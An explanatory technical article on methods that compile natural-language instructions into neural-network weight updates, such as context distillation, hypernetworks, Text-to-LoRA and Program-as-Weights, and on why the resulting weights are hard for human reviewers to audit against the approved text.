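# Turning natural-language instructions directly into model weights, and what it means for oversight

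## From written instructions to weight changes: the background

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. Developers usually set the weights by training, which means running an optimization procedure on examples of the behaviour they want. Since about 2021, researchers have also built systems that turn a written text, such as an instruction, specification or document, into a change to a network's weights, with no training run for that particular change. Such a change can be called a compiled update, and the text behind it the source text. This matters for oversight because a person can read and approve a page of English but not a file of several million numbers. The network runs on those numbers, however, and they may not match the text that the person approved.

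### Weights, training and prompts

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The weights of a layer form a matrix, W, so most of the layer's computation is the multiplication Wx, where x is the list of incoming numbers. A language model stacks many such matrices and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one).

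Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. An algorithm called backpropagation works backward from the output layer to compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats on batch after batch of examples. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the resulting weights as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, the old weights plus an accumulated change. Nobody chooses this change, which results from the examples and the optimizer.

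A prompt is text added to the front of the input. It does not change the weights, so its effect ends when it is removed. Prompts are easy to read, but they take up room in the context window (the limited stretch of text a model can process at once) and add computation to every query. Putting an instruction into the weights would avoid these problems, but it takes more than fine-tuning on the instruction's text, which has a different effect from prompting. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) illustrates the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. With the list in its prompt, a language model gives a very high probability to 64 as the next item. After fine-tuning on the list, the model does not give 64 a high probability at the start of a new text, though it picks up the counting pattern if the sequence continues. In symbols, a prompt C yields the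 conditional distribution P(X|C), while fine-tuning on C shifts the general distribution P(X) toward texts that look like C. By the same logic, a model fine-tuned on the sentence "answer in French" becomes more likely to write that sentence, but may still answer in English.

### Small updates: W + BA

Most systems that turn text into weights produce an adapter rather than a full set of weights. The adapter is usually of the kind that Hu and colleagues introduced as low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The original matrix W stays frozen, and the layer uses W + BA in its place. If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. BA has the same shape as W but is set by far fewer numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the count as r(d + k), with 8 and 4,096 as example values. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries.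 A rank-8 update to it takes 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, or one for every 256 entries in the original.

For GPT-3, a model of 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file that each new task requires from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. An adapter that small can be generated all at once by another network. An operator can add BA to W, so that the adapted model runs as fast as the original, and can easily remove the adapter later by subtracting BA to recover W. The low rank limits the directions in which a layer's output can move, but it does not confine the effect to a few inputs, because the adapter changes the output to some degree for almost any input to the layer.

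### Three routes from text to weights

Text can become a weight change through ordinary training on data made from the text, through a trained weight generator, or through an author model.

The standard example of ordinary training is context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would behave with the prompt. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* introduced it with the loss

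L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here p₀ is the original model with the prompt C in its context, p_θ is the model in training, which never receives C, and X is text from a large corpus. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) extended the method to step-by-step reasoning: the teacher works through a problem in a scratch-pad, and the student is trained to give the final answer directly. *RoDeL* (2026) applies a recent version to documents. One model generates questions from the document alone, and the base model answers them with the document in its context. A new adapter, which initially leaves the model unchanged, is then trained to reproduce the probabilities behind those answers without the document in the prompt.

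In the 2021 experiments, the prompt was a set of fourteen model conversations, and human raters preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time. With newer methods, the distilled model can outperform the prompted one. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, let the student write its own answers and correct them token by token against the prompted teacher, so that it trains on the kind of text it will later have to continue. They distilled a system prompt for medical questions into a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Its accuracy was 59.4% without the prompt, 66.4% with it, 71.0% after the older form of distillation and 76.3% after theirs. That last figure is about ten points above the prompted model's, which means that the prompt doesn't fully describe what went into the weights. Training on medical questions presumably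 contributed something too. *When Context Returns* (2026) found that putting the original prompt back in front of a distilled student often lowers its performance, even on problems that it already solved without the prompt.

Context distillation needs a separate optimization run for every new text, which *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) calls too slow for interactive use. A weight generator, or hypernetwork, removes that run. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) describes the move from one to the other: rather than distil each task by gradient descent, train one network across many tasks to predict what distillation would have produced. (Its own generator predicts the activations of a few special tokens, a close relative of weights.) *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) gives the general objective:

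min over φ of E[ L( f_{g_φ(z)}(x), y ) ]

The generator g, which has its own weights φ, maps a description z to the weights of a target network f. The target network uses those weights to process an input x, and the loss L compares its output with the right answer y. Backpropagation carries the gradient back through the target network and into the generator, and the training step updates φ. After many thousands of steps over many descriptions, the generator can produce weights for a new z in a single forward pass, which is one run from input to output without computing a gradient.

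A weight generator still needs gradient descent, but only to train its own parameters, φ. After that, it produces each update in one forward pass. This matters for auditing because the generator's training data influence every update but do not appear in the source text.

The remaining route uses an author model, a general-purpose language model that works out the new weights itself. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues named the practice in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026). In their experiments, a frontier model reasons about what each part of a network computes, or should compute, and changes the weights accordingly. It is not allowed to write a training loop. Gradient descent produced the author model, but nobody trained it specifically to output weights. *NeuroGen* (2025), by contrast, is a weight generator, although it also starts from a language model. It fine-tunes that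 model on the weights of already trained networks, then on the accuracy of the small classifiers it produces, and an added layer converts the model's internal activations into the new weights.

### From program compilers to instruction-conditioned generators

The oldest work in this line compiled programs into neural networks. Bunel, Desmaison and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Neural Compilation*, trace it to Siegelmann, who described how to build a network that performs the same operations as a given program, and to compilers by Gruau and colleagues for an extended version of Pascal and by Neto and colleagues for a language called NETDEF. These compilers, which began in the 1990s, translated programs exactly, turning each elementary step into a group of neurons with prescribed connections and weights. Gradient descent could not improve the result, because small changes to the prescribed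 weights produced invalid operations. Tracr, a later compiler, builds transformers from programs. The idea of learning to generate weights has a separate origin in Schmidhuber's 1992 proposal that one network produce context-dependent weight changes for another. Ha, Dai and Le (2016), in *HyperNetworks*, gave the idea its present name and trained both networks together by gradient descent. In one test on handwritten digits, a hypernetwork with 4,240 parameters expanded a list of four numbers into 12,544 weights of an image classifier, which then scored 99.24%, against 99.28% for the same classifier with ordinary training. The four numbers were also learned in training, so no one could have written them as an instruction.

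Written instructions took that place a few years later. Ye and Ren's Hypter generated small add-on layers from task descriptions in 2021, and two larger systems, both built on the language model T5, followed in late 2022. *HyperTuning* (Phang, Mao and colleagues, 2022) trained a generator that turns a task definition, a few worked examples or both into a LoRA adapter for a frozen T5, or into a prefix, a set of vectors inserted into each attention layer. *HINT* (Ivison, Bhagia and colleagues, 2022) generated prefixes and small extra layers once per task, and fine-tuned the underlying model along with the generator.

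HINT's appeal was that it reduced computation. A model of N parameters that receives an instruction of t tokens with each of n inputs of i tokens needs roughly N × n(t + i) operations. HINT processes the instruction once and needs roughly N(t + ni). With a 200-token instruction and a hundred 100-token inputs, that is about a third of the computation, and Ivison and colleagues measured savings of two to four times on a benchmark of 119 tasks absent from training. They also report that HINT takes far more computation to train than an ordinary model and is worthwhile only with long instructions and more than about a hundred inputs per task.

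Accuracy was the weaker point. On the same benchmark, which scores the overlap between a model's answer and a reference answer, Phang and colleagues reached 38.9 from the task definition alone with a 3-billion-parameter T5. A fully fine-tuned T5 with the definition in its input reached 46.6. HINT came much closer to its own baseline, but it had help. Besides the generated modules, it kept an encoded copy of the instruction and passed that to the part of the model that writes the answer. Ivison and colleagues removed the pieces one at a time, again at 3 billion parameters:

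| How the instruction reaches the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Full text with every input (ordinary model) | 48.9 |
| Generated modules and encoded copy (HINT) | 47.2 |
| Encoded copy only | 40.9 |
| Generated modules only | 32.1 |
| Generated LoRA adapter only | 12.1 to 12.6 |
| No instruction at all | 12.4 |

The encoded copy helped more than the generated modules, and a generated LoRA adapter alone did no better than omitting the instruction. This was probably due to the generator and its training rather than LoRA itself, since HyperTuning's LoRA version, which had ten times as many steps of preparatory training, also scored 38.9. Still, as of 2022 the most reliable way to make a model follow an instruction was to keep some form of the instruction available to it. Later systems such as Text-to-LoRA, which generates an adapter from a task description, have to be judged against that baseline.

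### Four questions for any weight change

Methods differ in how exactly they can specify the change. For the compilers of the 1990s, the source text was a program, with one correct output for each input. An English instruction leaves some cases open, and a generator or an author model will settle them somehow. In fine-tuning, the examples specify the change, and they can also leave open the cases nobody thought to include.

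A changed network can be checked by running it on test inputs or by a weight audit, which inspects the numbers without running the network. In a few small cases, a certificate can prove that the output is right on every input of a stated set. Weight audits have long been difficult because many different weight settings compute the same function, as *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains in detail. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the matrices but not the behaviour. Comparing raw numbers therefore cannot settle whether two networks do the same thing. A generator's history can also be hard to check. Ivison and colleagues note that pretraining on a large corpus makes it difficult to document exactly which data their system has seen.

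One test of a weight change is whether it holds on new inputs, which for fine-tuning means inputs unlike the training examples. A weight generator can fail at two points. The source text may be unlike anything in the generator's training data, and the updated network may then receive inputs that the text does not cover. A good score on familiar kinds of instruction is therefore weak evidence that the generator will handle an unusual one.

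Changing a model's weights can have side effects, which are changes in behaviour that neither the source text nor the training examples specified. Finding them requires testing the network on tasks unrelated to the instruction. Ye and colleagues ran such a test after distilling written advice about a grid-navigation game into a small Qwen model. Its score on an unrelated test of instruction-following fell from 67.3 to 65.1 with the older form of context distillation, but only to 67.1 with theirs. The advice was the same in both cases, so reading it would not have shown which model had lost more.

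## Text-to-LoRA: an adapter from a task description

Text-to-LoRA is a weight generator that turns a short description of a task into a LoRA adapter for a frozen language model. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues at Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. In the 2022 experiments with HINT, a generated LoRA adapter alone had done no better than leaving the instruction out. Text-to-LoRA does far better than that no-instruction baseline, and its average score on ten benchmarks is also higher than the same model's score with the description in its prompt.

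Several later systems build on Text-to-LoRA. *vSFT* (2026) attributes its appeal to the fact that people can store and edit adapters as natural language and turn them into weights only when needed. This is useful for oversight only if changing the words produces the corresponding change in the network. Text-to-LoRA is a good test case because its developers and an outside group have both varied the description and measured the effect.

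### How a description becomes an adapter

In the main experiments, the frozen model is Mistral-7B-Instruct, a chat model with about 7 billion weights. The adapter changes the query and value matrices in each of the model's 32 layers. These matrices are part of the attention mechanism, which lets the model use information from earlier tokens while processing the current one. At rank 8, the updates to the 64 matrices contain 3.4 million numbers in total.

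Generation takes three steps. A separate, pretrained embedding model called gte-large-en-v1.5 first converts the description z into a vector of fixed length, e(z). The system then joins this vector to two short learned codes, E[m] for the type of matrix (query or value) and E[l] for the layer. Finally, an ordinary multilayer network g, with weights φ, maps the joined vector to the matrices A and B for that one place in the model:

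ΔW(m, l) = BA, where (A, B) = g_φ( [ e(z), E[m], E[l] ] )

The 64 inputs differ only in their codes. The network processes them in one batch, so generating a whole adapter takes a single forward pass.

The generator therefore receives only an embedding of the description, not the words themselves. Two descriptions with nearly the same embedding produce nearly the same adapter, even if the difference between them might matter to a reader. An earlier generator, in *From Instance Training to Instruction Learning* (2024), had access to more of the instruction. Its encoder came from the language model itself, and the generator's layers could attend to every token of the encoded instruction before a two-layer network produced the LoRA matrices. Text-to-LoRA is simpler, but everything the description contributes has to fit into one vector.

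Most of the generator's own weights are in its last layer, because that layer has so many numbers to output. Abdalla, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *Zhyper*, trained Text-to-LoRA again for comparison with a design of their own, and they list a final hidden layer of 512 units. A query update alone consists of 65,536 numbers, so its output layer needs 512 × 65,536, or 33.6 million weights. Charakorn and colleagues built three sizes of generator to see how far they could shrink this layer. The blogger chanmuzi, in a detailed Korean-language reading of the paper, explains what each one outputs:

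| Size | Weights | What one output contains | Extra codes in the input | Outputs per adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 55 million | A and B for one matrix | none | 64 |
| M | 34 million | A or B for one matrix | which of the two | 128 |
| S | 5 million | one row of A or one column of B | which of the two, and which rank | 1,024 |

The S generator is only about one and a half times as large as a single adapter because it uses the same small output layer 1,024 times.

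### Copying adapters or optimizing the task

Charakorn and colleagues trained the generator in two ways. Reconstruction starts from a library of finished adapters, each made by ordinary fine-tuning on one task. The generator learns to reproduce them from their descriptions, with the average absolute difference as its loss:

L(φ) = E_i | ΔW_i − g_φ(u_i) |

Here ΔW_i is a finished adapter and u_i is the joined vector for its description. The other method, supervised fine-tuning, has no target adapters. It uses the general hypernetwork objective from the previous section, with the error in the adapted model's answers as the loss.

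Reconstruction works well for storing known adapters. In one test, the library held nine adapters, each fine-tuned for one benchmark, such as GSM8K (school mathematics problems) or ARC (science questions). The regenerated adapters matched the originals on the corresponding test sets and scored higher on two commonsense benchmarks, PIQA and WinoGrande. According to chanmuzi, the developers explain the higher scores by saying that imprecise copying removes some of the originals' overfitting. The re-run by Abdalla and colleagues makes this plausible at least for WinoGrande, where an adapter trained on the benchmark itself scored 57.0 and one trained on hundreds of other tasks scored 60.5.

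The nine-adapter result is less surprising for the largest generator, L, than for the smallest, S. Nine adapters hold about 31 million numbers, so L, with 55 million weights, could in principle memorize them. S has to compress them roughly sixfold. Compression matters more with a large library, because one adapter for each of 479 tasks would come to 1.6 billion numbers, about thirty times the size of L. According to Sakana AI's *Text-to-LoRA* page, the system can encode hundreds of adapters, and the compression is lossy but keeps their performance.

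Reconstruction does much worse on tasks outside the library. Generators trained directly on task performance averaged 66.3% on unseen benchmarks, while those trained by reconstruction averaged 61.8%, according to The Decoder's *New method adapts language models without training*. The unmodified model reaches 60.6% with the task description in its prompt, only about one point less than the generators trained by reconstruction.

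The likely reason is that similar tasks do not have similar adapters. Charakorn and colleagues compared the similarity of pairs of descriptions with the similarity of the corresponding adapters' weights, and chanmuzi reports a correlation close to zero. Description similarity did correlate with benchmark performance. Adapters with related functions therefore exist, but they are scattered across weight space because separate training runs can reach different solutions. A generator can memorize such a library, but the library provides little basis for interpolating between its entries. Direct training avoids this problem by accepting any adapter that produces good answers, so the generator can give related tasks related weights.

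A second difficulty is purely algebraic. For any invertible r × r matrix M, BM and M⁻¹A have the same product as B and A, so one update has infinitely many factorizations. A loss that compares the factors separately would penalize differences that don't affect behaviour. *LoRAGen* (2026), a later generator, therefore trains on the full product. This removes the ambiguity in the factors, but not the scatter among adapters whose products differ.

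### Scores on unseen benchmarks

The training tasks came from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of language tasks with written definitions. Charakorn and colleagues set aside 11 tasks for evaluation and removed 10 that overlapped with the test benchmarks, which left 479, each with 128 descriptions. *LoRA Adapters On Tap*, an article on the system, quotes a description for mathematics problems that begins, "This task challenges your problem-solving abilities through mathematical reasoning." The description also calls for careful reading and systematic work toward a final result. It doesn't mention the form or length of the answer, or what to do if the problem contains an error, so the adapter's behavior on those points comes from the training examples.

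The ten test benchmarks cover science questions, commonsense reasoning, reading, mathematics and programming. The table shows average scores in percent from the original experiments and from the re-run by Abdalla and colleagues. Both used the largest generator, and the re-run figures are for rank 8.

| Mistral-7B-Instruct with | Original | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 55.8 | not repeated |
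| Task description in the prompt | 60.6 | not repeated |
| One adapter trained on all 479 tasks | 66.3 | 65.4 |
| Text-to-LoRA adapter | 67.7 | 66.7 |

Adapters trained on the benchmarks still do better. On the eight benchmarks where *LoRA Adapters On Tap* makes the comparison, they averaged 75.8%, against 73.9% for Text-to-LoRA, 71.9% for the multi-task adapter and 60.0% for the unmodified model. Text-to-LoRA came within two points of fine-tuning without any examples of the task, which is a strong result, but the gap was much larger on some benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a scene, the task-specific adapter in the re-run scored 87.9% and the Text-to-LoRA adapter 63.1%. The multi-task adapter scored 63.4%, so the task description didn't help there.

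The multi-task adapter is the most informative comparison because it is the same for every task and uses no description. It achieves 10.5 of the 11.9 points that Text-to-LoRA gains over the unmodified model, so the descriptions cannot explain the whole gain. Generating a separate adapter from each description adds the other 1.4 points, or 1.3 in the re-run. Abdalla and colleagues also compared the methods' rankings across benchmarks and found no significant difference between Text-to-LoRA and the multi-task adapter, though a test on only ten benchmarks can easily miss a small real advantage.

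The same point complicates the seven-point lead over prompting, because the generator was trained on the 479 tasks and the prompted model was not. A fairer comparison would be with the multi-task adapter when the description is also in the prompt, but the re-run does not include this.

Abdalla and colleagues' own design, Zhyper, offers further evidence that the text contributes little. Zhyper learns one A and one B for each matrix and keeps them for all descriptions. The description sets only a list of scaling factors s, one per rank:

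ΔW = B diag(s) A

With 64 matrices at rank 8, Zhyper generates only 512 numbers from the description. The other 3.4 million are set before anyone writes one. Zhyper still averaged 65.9%, less than a point below Text-to-LoRA. Such a design might also be easier to audit, because the directions in which a description can push the model are known in advance.

Charakorn and colleagues show on their conference poster that training on more tasks raised scores on unseen benchmarks, although chanmuzi notes that the smallest generator scored slightly lower when trained on all 479 tasks, probably because it lacked capacity. Experiments with Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B followed a similar pattern, so the results are not specific to Mistral. According to The Decoder, performance on a new task depends on how closely it resembles the training tasks.

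### What happens when the description changes

To test whether the description matters, Charakorn and colleagues generated adapters from descriptions that matched the benchmark and from others that did not. The mismatched descriptions led to lower scores. They also plotted the generator's internal activations and found that different tasks formed separate clusters, with the two programming benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval, close together. The generator therefore responds to the subject of the description rather than producing the same multi-task adapter every time.

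The evidence on paraphrases is weaker. The generator is trained on 128 wordings of each task alongside the same examples, which should teach it to treat them alike. Benchmark scores are averages over three descriptions, so they do not show how much results varied among the three. The most concrete evidence is a single GSM8K problem about counting sheep. As The Decoder describes it, the unmodified model got the problem wrong, and so did an adapter made from a generic description. Adapters made from two task-focused descriptions got it right by different calculations. chanmuzi adds that one description stressed mathematical reasoning and the other programming skill, and takes the example as a sign that users can steer the model through the wording. In this one problem, a change of emphasis that a reviewer might approve as a matter of style altered how the model reasoned.

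Vague descriptions lower performance, but even random ones do not ruin it. The developers' notes on their published code, as summarized in SourcePulse's *text-to-lora*, say that a directly trained generator can produce "reasonable" adapters from random descriptions. The word is loose, but the finding fits the multi-task comparison. One can think of each adapter as the sum of two parts:

ΔW(z) = ΔW_common + ΔW_text(z)

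The common part holds what helped across most of the 479 tasks, such as answering in the expected form, and the other part depends on the description. A random description would spoil the second part but leave most of the first intact. This split is an interpretation of the scores, since nobody appears to have measured the two parts separately in Text-to-LoRA, but Zhyper's results make it more credible.

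This creates a problem for anyone relying on the text as a record. A conventional compiler rejects a program that breaks the rules of the language, but Text-to-LoRA accepts any text, because every string has an embedding and every embedding yields an adapter. An operator who pasted in the wrong description would get no error message, and the resulting model might perform well enough for the mistake to go unnoticed.

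The hardest test of the descriptions comes from adapting models to cultures. Abdalla and colleagues trained both Zhyper and Text-to-LoRA to do this, using questions and answers from Reddit forums such as AskFrance and AskAnAfrican. A language model wrote a description of each culture from samples of the same posts, and the researchers added commands such as "Live by European principles" to the descriptions. They then tested the adapted models on CulturalBench, a set of questions about customs in 45 countries and regions. In the benchmark's easy format, the model chooses from four answers. In the hard format, it judges each of the same four answers true or false and must get all of them right.

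With descriptions of world regions, Text-to-LoRA raised the easy score from 55.9% to 64.2% but lowered the hard score from 32.4% to 25.4%. A single adapter trained on all the regions, with no description, scored higher on both, at 66.2% and 34.8%. Text-to-LoRA did better with descriptions of countries, scoring 64.6% and 33.1%. These figures come from a group promoting a rival method, and the Reddit posts used for training are noisy. Still, someone reading the description "Live by European principles" would have no reason to expect a model that is better at picking the right answer but worse at judging the same answers one at a time.

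### Behaviour outside the described task

Training leaves the base model's stored weights unchanged, which Charakorn and colleagues write preserves its useful capabilities. But an attached adapter also affects how the model responds to inputs unrelated to the task description.

The benchmark scores are little help in judging behaviour on those inputs, because each score measures an adapter on the task it was generated for. The mismatched descriptions come closest to a test of other behaviour, since they amount to using an adapter made for one task on another. Those adapters scored lower than adapters from matched descriptions, as they should if adapters are specialized, but showing damage would require a comparison with the unmodified model. The cultural test included that comparison, and there was a loss on the hard format.

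None of the ten benchmarks tests whether the model refuses requests it should refuse or corrects a user's mistaken opinion. An adapter for mathematics problems could make a model more compliant, or just terser, without changing its accuracy on GSM8K. The training data make such changes possible even when the description is harmless. Abdalla and colleagues acknowledge that they did not filter their Reddit data for political or linguistic correctness and that some of it may be harmful. The generator learned from those posts what a command to adopt a Japanese mindset means, but nothing in the command indicates that the posts may be harmful.

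With conventional fine-tuning, a developer can test each adapter for such side effects before release. Text-to-LoRA produces a new adapter for every new description, so a developer can test only a sample in advance. Sakana AI hopes the method will let non-technical users specialize models by describing a task in plain language, and those users are unlikely to run such tests.

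## Program-as-Weights: a small model compiled from a specification

Text-to-LoRA adapts a chat model to a broad kind of task, and most of its gain does not depend on the description. *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) has the narrower aim of compiling a specification into a single function that takes one piece of text and returns another, such as one that repairs a malformed data file or separates urgent emails from the rest. The paper calls these "fuzzy functions", meaning tasks that people can easily describe but cannot easily write as rules. The specification has to matter more here than the description does in Text-to-LoRA, because the same email can require different outputs under different specifications.

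### From specification to answer

The function runs on a frozen language model called the interpreter. In the main version this is Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion weights and is small enough to run on a laptop. The compiler uses two copies of a larger model, Qwen3-4B. One copy is unmodified, and Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the other to produce adapters.

Suppose a user writes, "Classify if this email requires immediate attention." The unmodified copy first rewrites this as a pseudo-program, a short text that describes the task and gives a few sample inputs and outputs. The prompt for this step calls for three to six examples in under 250 tokens and includes a warning that the interpreter will not receive the original specification. It also calls for edge cases and an output format. The user's sentence gives neither, so the compiler has to choose the labels and the criteria for urgency.

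The fine-tuned copy then processes the specification, the pseudo-program and 64 extra tokens whose values it learned in training. A small network called the mapper averages the model's activations at those 64 positions into one vector and converts the vector into a LoRA adapter. The system compresses the adapter to about four bits per weight and packs it with the pseudo-program into a file of about 23 megabytes. The whole process takes 2.3 seconds on the developers' server, including 0.15 seconds to generate the adapter.

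To classify an email, the user's computer attaches the adapter to the interpreter, puts the pseudo-program in front of the email and runs the model. In sample results from ProgramAsWeights, the organization that distributes the system, a program called email-triage returns "immediate" for a message that a thesis committee needs a signature by the end of the day and "wait" for a newsletter about a spring picnic. To run a second function, the same interpreter needs only another adapter and pseudo-program. infocruncher independently rebuilt the compilation software and reports, in *fuzzy functions with program as weights*, that each call takes 40 to 100 milliseconds on an Apple computer.

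Training the compiler follows the general hypernetwork objective. For a specification s, pseudo-program p, input x and correct output y, the loss is

L = −(1/|y|) Σₜ log P( yₜ | p, x, y₁…yₜ₋₁ ; θ₀ + ΔW(s, p) )

Here θ₀ stands for the interpreter's frozen weights and ΔW for the generated adapter. The loss is low when the adapted interpreter gives a high probability to each token of the correct output. Training changes only the mapper and the fine-tuned copy of the compiler.

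Zhang and colleagues built FuzzyBench, a dataset of 10 million examples in more than 800 subcategories, to supply the training examples. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote both the specifications and the examples. When a user's specification leaves a case open, the adapter will therefore tend to handle it as GPT-5.2 handled similar cases.

### How 25,088 coefficients set 40 million weights

Text-to-LoRA's generator outputs every number in the adapter. The mapper in Program-as-Weights outputs only the proportions in which to mix a fixed set of matrices. The adapter changes seven matrices in each layer of the interpreter, four in the attention mechanism and three in the part that follows it. For each of the seven types, the mapper has learned 64 basis matrices for A and 64 for B. In layer l, the update to the matrix of type m is

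A(l, m) = Σᵢ aᵢ(l, m) Âᵢ(m)

B(l, m) = Σⱼ bⱼ(l, m) B̂ⱼ(m)

ΔW(l, m) = B(l, m) A(l, m)

where i and j run from 1 to 64, and the last line omits a constant scale factor. The basis matrices Â and B̂ are the same in every layer and for every function. Only the coefficients a and b depend on the specification.

Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers, so a complete adapter needs 28 × 7 × 64 × 2 = 25,088 coefficients. This count matches the settings in ProgramAsWeights' *paw-4b-qwen3-0.6b*, the description of the released compiler, which lists 64 bases, seven matrix types and a LoRA rank of 64. At that rank, the adapter has 40.4 million weights, the size ProgramAsWeights gives for its compiled programs. (infocruncher's figure of 38.5 million is the same number in units of 1,048,576.) Each coefficient accounts for about 1,600 adapter weights. With the bases, 50 kilobytes of coefficients would be enough to rebuild,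 apart from rounding, an adapter that takes up 23 megabytes on disk.

The compiler therefore cannot set any one adapter weight independently. Raising aᵢ in one layer shifts the whole matrix A in that layer by a multiple of Âᵢ. An adapter has 40.4 million weights, but the adapters the compiler can produce lie on a surface of at most 25,088 dimensions. The true limit is lower because the mapper computes every coefficient from one averaged vector with a few thousand entries. This restricts which changes can occur together, but does not necessarily rule out any single direction of change. For each matrix type, the 64 B-bases have 4,096 columns in total, more than the number of outputs of any matrix in the interpreter.

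Sharing a limited set of bases across layers seems to reduce accuracy very little. In a smaller training run, doubling the number of bases raised the score only from 62.23% to 62.27%. Giving each layer its own bases, which allows more adapters, lowered it to 60.28%. Zhang and colleagues also tried several other mappers that were more flexible in principle, but all of them did worse. The researchers have no theoretical explanation for this.

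Like the fixed matrices in Zhyper, these bases could also help with a weight audit. Multiplied out, every update is a weighted sum of the products B̂ⱼÂᵢ, and each matrix type has only 4,096 of these. An auditor could study them once rather than start again with each adapter. Because the released files include the bases, the auditor could also test whether a given adapter is a mixture of them, allowing for compression error. An adapter that fails this test did not come unaltered from this compiler, but passing would not show whether the adapter follows its specification. Both uses are only possibilities.

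### Results on FuzzyBench and on users' own specifications

The FuzzyBench test uses specifications that do not appear in the training data. Zhang and colleagues report results for the full test set and for a filtered set containing only the examples on which GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini agree. They also collected 1,618 specifications that people submitted to the public demo and had GPT-5.4 write one test example for each. The table gives the percentage of outputs that match the reference exactly.

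| Method | FuzzyBench, filtered | FuzzyBench, full | Users' specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, prompted | 9.84 | 17.26 | 32.32 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 49.63 | 43.51 | 46.60 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 68.70 | 53.20 | 51.85 |
| Program-as-Weights on Qwen3-0.6B | 73.78 | 57.20 | 50.68 |

On the filtered set, the compiled functions score 64 points higher than the same small model with a prompt, and five points higher than a prompted Qwen3-32B, which is about fifty times its size. The lead over Qwen3-32B is specific to FuzzyBench. Qwen3-32B is about one point ahead on the users' specifications and two to eight points ahead on four other text benchmarks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which has downloadable weights and is smaller than Qwen3-32B, is a stronger comparison, scoring 85.45% on the filtered set from a prompt alone.

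Scoring by exact match probably favours the compiled functions on FuzzyBench, because a correct answer in the wrong format counts as an error. The compiler could learn the dataset's formats from millions of examples, whereas a prompted model has to guess whatever the specification leaves out. Formatting made a large difference when Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of the outputs for users' specifications by hand. They judged 65% correct, while exact match had accepted 48%. They did not report the same check for the prompted models, which may have lost at least as many points.

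The users' specifications are therefore a better guide to ordinary use. On them, the gain over prompting the same small model falls from 64 points to 18, which is still large, and a 0.6-billion-weight model performs about as well as a 32-billion-weight model of the same family. The result comes from a single training run, but chance is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

Ordinary code is another alternative, and a reviewer can read it line by line. On FuzzyBench's filtered set, programs written by a language model scored only 35.81%, which suggests that many of these tasks do not suit fixed rules. Zhang and colleagues also grouped 100 specifications, each with four examples, by how well generated Python code did on them. For 33 specifications, the code failed every example, while the compiled functions got 63.6% of the examples right. For 30 others, the code got all four examples right and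 the compiled functions got 80.8%, so compiling to weights loses accuracy as well as readability when ordinary code works.

The compiled functions also have predictable weaknesses. infocruncher found that they did noticeably worse on tasks that required multi-step reasoning, calendar arithmetic or manipulating individual characters. Zhang and colleagues saw similar errors in numerical calculations and in locating the start and end of a passage. In a small sample of FuzzyBench examples on safety, verification and specialist knowledge, 61.4% of the outputs were correct. The dataset includes tasks like finding passwords in a text or judging whether a command is dangerous, where an unnoticed error could do harm.

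### Typos, ambiguity and the readable half

Real specifications contain mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues altered the wording of the test specifications and compiled them again. An earlier checkpoint of the system scored 66.9% on the originals. Heavy typos lowered this to 66.2%, paraphrasing to 66.1%, and added ambiguity to 65.1%. With all the kinds of noise combined, the score was 63.3%.

These averages are reassuring about typos, since a misspelled specification usually has the same meaning, but they are harder to interpret for ambiguity. A small drop means that the compiler usually chose the reading behind the reference answer, even though the specification no longer made clear which reading was intended. The user gets a working function and no warning that the specification was ambiguous. Individual outputs can also change while the average stays almost constant, because gains on some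 examples offset losses on others.

The pseudo-program can make such choices visible. One FuzzyBench specification describes a function that splits a line of comma-separated data into fields, but does not specify the output format. The pseudo-program adds that the output should be a list of strings. A user who wanted something else could notice this before running the function. Text-to-LoRA's generator, by contrast, encodes such choices in the adapter and produces no text to check.

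To test how faithful these restatements are, Zhang and colleagues had two people answer 100 test inputs. For each input, one person used the original specification and the other used only the pseudo-program, and neither saw the reference answer. Answers based on the original matched the reference 92 times, and those based on the pseudo-program matched it 88 times. The restatements therefore kept nearly all of the meaning, though they may have lost some in a few cases.

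They also make the interpreter less sensitive to badly written input. Zhang and colleagues trained a variant in which the interpreter received the raw specification instead. Accuracy fell from 64.4% to 62.9% on clean specifications and from 61.1% to 56.6% on those with heavy typos. They attribute the difference to the 4B model correcting the text before the small model uses it.

But in the same experiment, replacing the readable pseudo-program lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points when the specification was clean. Most of the improvement over prompting must therefore come from the adapter, which Zhang and colleagues describe as opaque and compare to a compiled binary. The adapter also depends very little on the pseudo-program. Accuracy was 64.1% when the compiler generated the adapter from the specification alone, compared with 64.4% when it used both the specification and the pseudo-program.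 A reviewer who approves the pseudo-program has checked the interpreter's prompt but not the change to its weights.

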